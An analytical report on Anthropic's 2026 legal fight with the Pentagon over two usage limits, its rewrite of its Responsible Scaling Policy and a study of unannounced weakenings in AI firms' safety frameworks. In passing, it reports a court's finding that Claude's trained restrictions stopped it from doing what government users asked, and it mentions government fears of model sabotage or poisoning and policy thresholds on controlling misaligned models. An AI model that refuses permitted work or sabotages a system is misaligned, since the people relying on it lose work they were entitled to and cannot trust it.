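Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, one of which requires challenges to be filed in a particular appeals court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on the same day in March.

| | District court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
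| What the law treats as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Whether bad intent is needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Advance notice | Anthropic should have had it | Any failure to give it did no lasting harm |
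| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The designation stands |

Lin found that the 2010 law concerns hidden sabotage, and that a company that states its terms openly is not a saboteur. She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had written the risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations give that job to a different official, and Michael was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the law requires the Pentagon to consider. The threat to compel supply and the "very close" email were also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

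The government's technical case against Anthropic changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that other suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in its questions and public criticism.

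Lin relied on the government's own words in ruling on free speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became hostile "through the press". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but objected to punishments that went far beyond that. She blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

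The D.C. Circuit read the newer law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said there was no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the court noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch off an installed model, but said the Pentagon will need new versions and can't rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber".

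This argument is better than the one about a remote switch, because tests can show that a new model refuses a particular order but can't cover every order someone might give in a war. But the argument applies to any developer's model, as the government conceded in the California case. Katsas and Rao thought Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term made the danger specific enough. They sided firmly with "the President and the Secretary of War" on whether elected officials or a company should weigh such risks.

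Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She said the majority's reading would give the next supplier a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security ...".

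The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws but conflict on speech. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. On speech, the majority had a good point, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing military work, and the break came only when it refused the term. But the refusal can't explain why the government also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work that had nothing to do with the military. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon because it refused the term, and the punishment was so broad because of the public dispute.

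Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

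### What the refusal cost

Within hours, Anthropic lost its place as the only AI developer on the military's classified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight other companies, so in about two months it had gone from depending on one supplier to choosing among several. Resource dependence theory would predict that the next company to object will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did.

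Removing Claude took longer than the 180 days, which ran out at the start of September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported on 25 September that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue the removal. Meanwhile, parts of the government were adopting Anthropic's newer technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

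The damage to Anthropic's other sales is harder to measure. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

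Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, before that forecast could be tested. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says that government staff and contractors could reportedly continue to use Claude afterwards. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

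By September Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in claiming a large loss, and outsiders can't check the figure. The government told Lin that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but she gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. Anthropic had still overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August, so the dispute did not stop its growth.

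### Where the customer ended and the state began

Some of the pressure on Anthropic was ordinary market pressure. A large customer wanted terms that the company would not give, so the customer went elsewhere. Other measures relied on powers that only a government has.

| What the government did or threatened | Could a private customer do the same? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude for the Pentagon | Yes | Both courts accept that it may |
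| Keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Yes, by specifying what it will accept | The D.C. Circuit upheld this; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| Make every federal agency stop using Claude | Only within its own group of companies | Lin blocked it |
| Forbid military contractors any business with Anthropic | Hardly ever | Lin blocked it; the government conceded that no law allowed it |
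| Force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | No | The government did not carry out the threat |

The label was also a coercive measure, even though the D.C. Circuit upheld it. A company that changes suppliers does not normally declare the old one a danger to the country.

The threatened punishment put far more money at risk than the contract did. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. That figure overstates F, the forgone profit in the keep-or-drop rule, because it doesn't subtract costs. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, and Anthropic thought it had an even chance of stopping the measures in court, the expected loss from the punishment was $1.5 billion, fifteen times the contract's maximum annual revenue. A company could easily refuse if it stood to lose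 only the contract, but it needed a much stronger reason to refuse once the threat was credible.

This kind of coercion also affects companies that never face it directly. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that now accepts all lawful uses may do so for the revenue or to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, and outsiders can't tell which from the contract.

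### Why the two limits held

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because the contract was small. But that doesn't explain why the company held out after Hegseth's threat, unless its leaders thought he was bluffing or expected to win in court. They had some grounds for both beliefs, since nobody had used the designation this way before, and the threat to declare the company dangerous was less believable alongside a threat to declare it indispensable.

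Reputation probably mattered more than it had in Anthropic's earlier concessions. The company had allowed offensive cyber operations in contract terms that attracted little attention. By late February 2026, the press was covering the last two limits, Amodei had defended such limits in a long essay and a newspaper interview, and Hegseth had set a public deadline. Anthropic could no longer give way unnoticed, so p, the chance of notice in the keep-or-drop rule, had risen to one. The Pentagon had made both refusing and giving in more damaging for Anthropic by making the dispute public.

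Anthropic might also have lost staff if it had given in, since it had recruited many of them with its promises about safety. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the limits were popular among the engineers it competes to hire. But there is no good evidence of how many of its own employees would have left.

The remaining explanation is that Anthropic believed in the limits. It told the California court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Companies say such things in lawsuits, so its conduct is better evidence. Amodei offered to give up the work before anyone had threatened the company, and he held to the limits when a rival was likely to take over. The argument that rivals will do the work anyway implies that refusing prevented little harm and should have seemed pointless. His case on weapons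 partly avoids this argument, because a company can reasonably refuse to supply an unreliable product even if others will sell theirs.

Anthropic's conviction had limits. It had already conceded most of its other restrictions on military use, and if Michael's account is right, it was willing to consider exceptions even to one of the two it kept. In the same month that it defied the Pentagon, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, though no government was pressing it to do so.

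## Anthropic's pledge to pause development

Anthropic made its pause pledge in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. No AI company had published a safety framework of this kind before. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic later widened the conditions under which it could set aside its own safeguards, then dropped the pledge in February 2026.

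### What the policy required

The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What a model can do | What Anthropic needed to have in place |
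|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing |
| 2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use | Basic security, rules for users, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security against thieves other than states, and a release only after expert testers fail to get dangerous help from the model |
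| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards lagged behind its ability to build them. It needed security against theft before it trained a more dangerous model, because someone could steal the model before its release. It also needed protections against misuse before anyone used the model.

A company that makes this promise also has to stop in time. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also accounts for better training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests would give a warning from 10 units onward. A model that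 passed at 9 units would be tested again at 36 and trigger the warning well before reaching 60.

Anthropic expected the pledge to cost it money, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause development. Customers would keep access to the models they already had during a pause.

The policy did change what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards, which include separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's models would not resist this kind of misuse nearly as well without something like the policy. He helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite.

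But Anthropic also relaxed several requirements shortly before it had to meet them. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin because it had found that it could not predict a model's abilities that precisely. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define level 4 before it reached level 3. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) gives reasons for these changes in its version history, and they may be good ones, since a company often discovers the faults in a rule when it first tries to apply it. The keep-or-drop rule predicts the same timing, because a company gives up little to keep a promise about future models until those models arrive.

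### The clause about competitors

In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The document allowed Anthropic to loosen its commitments substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible.

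The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar for using the clause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

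Suppose a rival is about to release a model that can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, without classifiers to block such help. The first version would have required Anthropic to keep its own classifiers running unless the situation amounted to an emergency, while the second would have allowed Anthropic to weaken them.

Anthropic did not announce this revision. It left the wider clause out of the eleven changes it called the most notable in its October 2024 changelog, and wrote instead that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

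In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added clauses that take other developers' actions into account. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised that February, recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and states that the company's own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it would still have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

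As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three because it applies only after a rival has released something. Anthropic's second version also covered rivals that were merely about to pass a threshold, and Google's clause is the loosest. All three let the company decide for itself whether its rivals' conduct is bad enough to trigger the clause.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

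| Before | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| No training or release of models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Dropped as a general promise |
| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Stronger security at higher thresholds, able to stop states from stealing a model | Now a recommendation to the industry |
| A written case that misaligned models are under control, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | That threshold removed; a similar case recommended to the industry at a higher one |
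| Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the overall risk and some unreleased models |
| No public list of safety goals with progress reports | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but that do not bind it |

A Risk Report has to explain why Anthropic thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If the explanation depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. That is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive and one other officer. But outside review is compulsory only for reports on "highly capable" models, which could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI itself. Anthropic has also cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions.

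The roadmap's early goals varied in difficulty. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, but Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

Version 3.0 also contains three promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

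A conditional form of the pause pledge survives, but Anthropic will rarely have the evidence to trigger it. Karnofsky himself writes that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, and rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as "pretty low". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the default stays in place, which now means weaker safeguards.

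Anthropic has since revised the policy at least four times. In April it stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, says that in other cases too the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It also reduces the group of employees who must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

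### When a lone pause makes the world safer

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

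A pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe by some amount, A, because the company does not build or release a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. It also raises the risk by some amount, B, because less careful rivals gain ground. The pause makes the world safer only if A is greater than B. Nobody knows the true values, but invented ones, in percentage points, can show what determines whether a pause helps.

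| Situation | Risk removed (A) | Risk added (B) | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a long lead | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 points safer |
| Rivals are several months behind | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 points safer |
| Rivals already sell an equally dangerous model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 points more dangerous |

In the last row, the pause removes little risk because a would-be attacker can use a rival's model. Anthropic's argument works well there, but its old policy already allowed for that case. In the first row, Anthropic still promises a delay under version 3.0 if the model is highly capable and the evidence of a lead is clear. The rewrite therefore matters most in the middle row, where Anthropic is ahead but not by enough to be sure of its lead. On these numbers, pausing would help there. A larger B would reverse that result, for instance if rivals were much more reckless or needed only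 a few months to take over the market.

B also depends on how long the pause lasts. In a pause of a few weeks, a company that kept selling its existing models would lose little ground and could continue its safety research. But Karnofsky expected the old policy to require a far longer pause. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he thought the company could not plausibly protect its models from state-backed thieves by then unless it paused, "potentially for years", or slowed down by a similar amount. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is not currently possible. The lone-pause argument is therefore strong against a promise to stop for as long as it takes, but much weaker against a promise to stop for, say, three months,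 which Anthropic could have kept.

A pause might also persuade others to act. If a pause has a chance q of prompting regulation or a wider slowdown that cuts the total risk by G, it is worthwhile when

A + (q × G) > B.

In the last row of the table, a pause breaks even if it has a 20% chance of causing such action and the action would remove 2 points of risk. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, and that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable danger will not cause the same reaction.

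Karnofsky thinks the signal could backfire. In today's politics, he writes, a company that paused alone would "look deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. If a failed alarm added 0.1 points of risk by making later warnings less believable, the break-even chance in the example would rise to about 24%. This increase is small, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a pause has anything like a one-in-five chance of getting governments to act. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance.

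One difficulty with the argument is that every developer can use it. If three companies each believe the other two will carry on, each has a reason to carry on, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Karnofsky replies that AI companies aren't in this situation, because some of those close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. He may be right about those companies, but a careful company that announces it won't stop first gives the others less reason to consider stopping.

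### The cost of declaring a threshold

Anthropic's second argument is that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold forces a ruinous pause, the people who make that judgment have a strong reason not to admit it. Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

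The tests are inconclusive, which leaves plenty of room for such pressure to influence decisions. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk is high. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

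This argument is more convincing than the first, because it comes from someone who watched the decisions and it reflects badly on the system he was helping to run. It also fits what happened in home health care, where agencies' ratings improved on the measures they reported themselves. But it supports more than one remedy. A company can make it easier to be honest about a bad result by removing the consequences, or it can let someone else decide whether the result is bad. Version 3.0 mostly removes the consequences. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", and think it could have done more to help create independent reviewers. Karnofsky answers that qualified reviewers with no ties to the company are hard to find, and that Anthropic is already trying out reviews it has not promised.

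Anthropic still has an incentive to define its remaining threshold for automated research narrowly, because crossing it can trigger outside review or a delay. The company has rewritten the definition twice. Since July, it has not counted the threshold as crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep overall progress level. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a sensible aim, but the clarification also makes the threshold harder to cross.

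### The charge of broken trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when it has a good reason, and that people should trust its next commitments less. He does not think Anthropic should have kept the pledge just because it had made it, and he thanks the company for admitting the change before it had to.

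Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the charge depends on how firmly it presented the pledge. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

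Two people at Anthropic largely concede the point. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Drake Thomas, an employee, wrote that many colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those who had acted badly. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people worried about safety. Anthropic had therefore already benefited from the pledge when it decided that keeping the pledge would be a mistake.

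Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, mainly about the change to the pause pledge, but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would abandon under pressure. They value the Risk Reports, particularly those on models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

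They also worried that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was reporting a general retreat. This doesn't show that Anthropic caused the retreat, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written clauses about competitors before Anthropic gave up its pledge.

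### Revenue, funding and the share listing

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake by the time it dropped the pledge, with annualised revenue of about $14 billion. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports the change alongside $30 billion in new funding and the success of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as heading for a "potential trillion-dollar IPO".

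Customers could have kept using the existing models during a pause, so Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue. But losing even a tenth of its annual sales would have cost it $1.4 billion, fourteen times the most its Pentagon contract could have brought in per year. If the pause had lasted years, Anthropic could have lost most of its business.

These figures show that the pledge had become expensive, but not that investors or the coming listing led Anthropic to drop it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something similar in January 2025. The share listing documents came months after the rewrite, so they are poor evidence of what the board was thinking when it approved the change. Anthropic was raising money and growing throughout the period, so a change on almost any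 date would have fallen close to some commercial milestone.

Karnofsky's own defence is better evidence of a commercial motive. He writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and that safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, and thinks that expensive rules with small benefits turn people against safety work. Even by his account, the cost to the business was part of the case for changing the policy. This is consistent with the keep-or-drop rule, but equally consistent with the pledge having been badly written, because nobody knew how to build the safeguards that made it so expensive in time.

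### The pause of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement disputing Anthropic's reputation for safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, and that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

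Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would halt the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company is delaying training as well. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Anthropic has now at least begun to slow down, nine months after it dropped its general promise to do so.

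The pause may have hurt Anthropic's business less than the lone-pause argument implies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to be short, or taken it as a sign of how powerful the next model is. Either way, they did not react as if Anthropic would lose its market to rivals by pausing.

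A voluntary pause is also easier to end than the one Anthropic promised in 2023. Under the old policy, training could resume only when the safeguards for the next level were in place, though Anthropic could rewrite the policy. The company can now end a pause whenever it likes, unless one of its promises about competitors applies. Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. In early December, the pause was less than a week old, and it was too soon to tell whether it would meet those conditions.

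## How often commitments are kept, weakened or dropped across companies

A few company histories can't show how often companies weaken or drop their commitments. Google's weapons ban and Anthropic's pause pledge are well documented because people noticed when the companies dropped them, while reporters rarely cover a company that keeps a routine promise. One way to avoid this bias is to count every promise in a whole set of documents. Researchers have done this for safety frameworks, and others have checked how many of the promises made to the White House in 2023 companies could show they had kept.

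### Tracing a promise between versions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one. The collection has 43 framework texts and nine companion documents, plus whatever each company published to explain each revision. Five developers had only ever issued one version, which left nothing to compare. The other seven were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, which produced 710 entries, one for each commitment. The procedure was as follows:

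1. List every commitment in the old version, however weakly worded, from "must" down to "may".
2. Find the passage in the new version that covers the same matter.
3. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. New commitments count as additions.
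4. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
5. Read the company's own account of the revision, and nothing else, and ask whether a reader would learn from it that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Three examples show how Zhu classified changes by whether companies announced them. In April 2026 Meta told readers that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but it wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu counted this as partly announced because readers could tell that the schedule had changed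 but not whether the discussions would be more or less frequent. OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. By 2025 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog was about this change, so Zhu counted it as silent.

The silent revision rate is the silent share of all material changes. Zhu calculated it in two ways, depending on how to treat the partly announced ones:

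strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% on the strict measure, which includes the partly announced ones, and 31% on the lenient measure, which does not. Anthropic announced that it had removed the pause pledge, but did not mention that it had also removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

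### What the revisions changed

Companies gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. Companies did not disclose 252 of them (64%) on a strict reading, which requires a clear announcement, or 118 (30%) on a lenient one, which also accepts a vague mention.

| Revision | Material changes, including additions | Weakened, removed or relocated, as a share of existing commitments that changed | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
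|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
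| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 88 | 65% | No account | No account |

Before the twelve revisions, the companies' documents contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time its document was revised. Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (43%), strengthened 76 (about 14%) and left the other 43% materially unchanged. Of the 306 commitments that changed materially, 75% were therefore weakened, removed or relocated. Companies also added 173 new commitments.

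Meta also added 57 commitments in a single revision, and a reader could reasonably think its new framework is better than the old one. Counting commitments isn't enough to judge this, because a count gives Microsoft's longer review interval the same weight as Meta's decision that it may now release some high-risk models.

Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 is the clearest exception to the general pattern. The company strengthened more commitments than it weakened, added 11, and had the lowest rates of silent changes of any revision in the table. However, it clearly announced eight of its ten improvements and none of its six weakenings. Meta also strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, as did xAI in a small December 2025 revision.

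Publishing longer explanations did little to increase the share of changes that companies clearly announced. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 and clearly announced a third of the changes, while Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and clearly announced about half. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave out changes less often, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of this. The reliable method is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked one of these redlines in full and found that it marked all five material changes. A reader of only the two written summaries would have missed two of them.

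Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label, mostly to fix typos or links. But in March 2025 Meta cut the words "match or" from the sentence that defined which models its framework covered, and still called the document version 1.1. The framework no longer covered models that equalled the best existing ones without exceeding them.

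### How far to trust the counts

On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem about as willing to mention the general area of a change when they weaken a commitment as when they strengthen it, but less willing to tell readers that the commitment got weaker. Zhu thinks decoupling explains this better than forgetfulness does, because busy staff would presumably forget good news as often as bad. But Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, and the people who write changelogs may just be proudest of what is new. Whatever the reason, vague accounts lower p, the chance of notice in the keep-or-drop rule.

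The weakest part of the study is the coding. No person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass, and two other Claude models checked reliability by coding a sample of fifty entries. This is a possible source of bias because Anthropic made 165 of the 392 changes, although Zhu settled the disputed entries and published all the data. The two models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

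This matters most for the lenient rate, which fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and moved many from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote, provided readers remember how demanding its standard is. The rates also depend on what is counted. The strict rate is 49% if Zhu counts whole sections instead of single commitments and treats a section as announced when the company clearly announced any change in it.

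Zhu measured texts, so the study can't show whether a company behaved worse after weakening a promise, or whether it behaved better than it had promised. Zhu also didn't collect figures on revenue, funding or rivals, so the counts can't show whether a company changed a rule because of commercial pressure or because it found the rule was badly written. Without similar counts for other kinds of corporate policy, nobody can say whether 64% is unusual.

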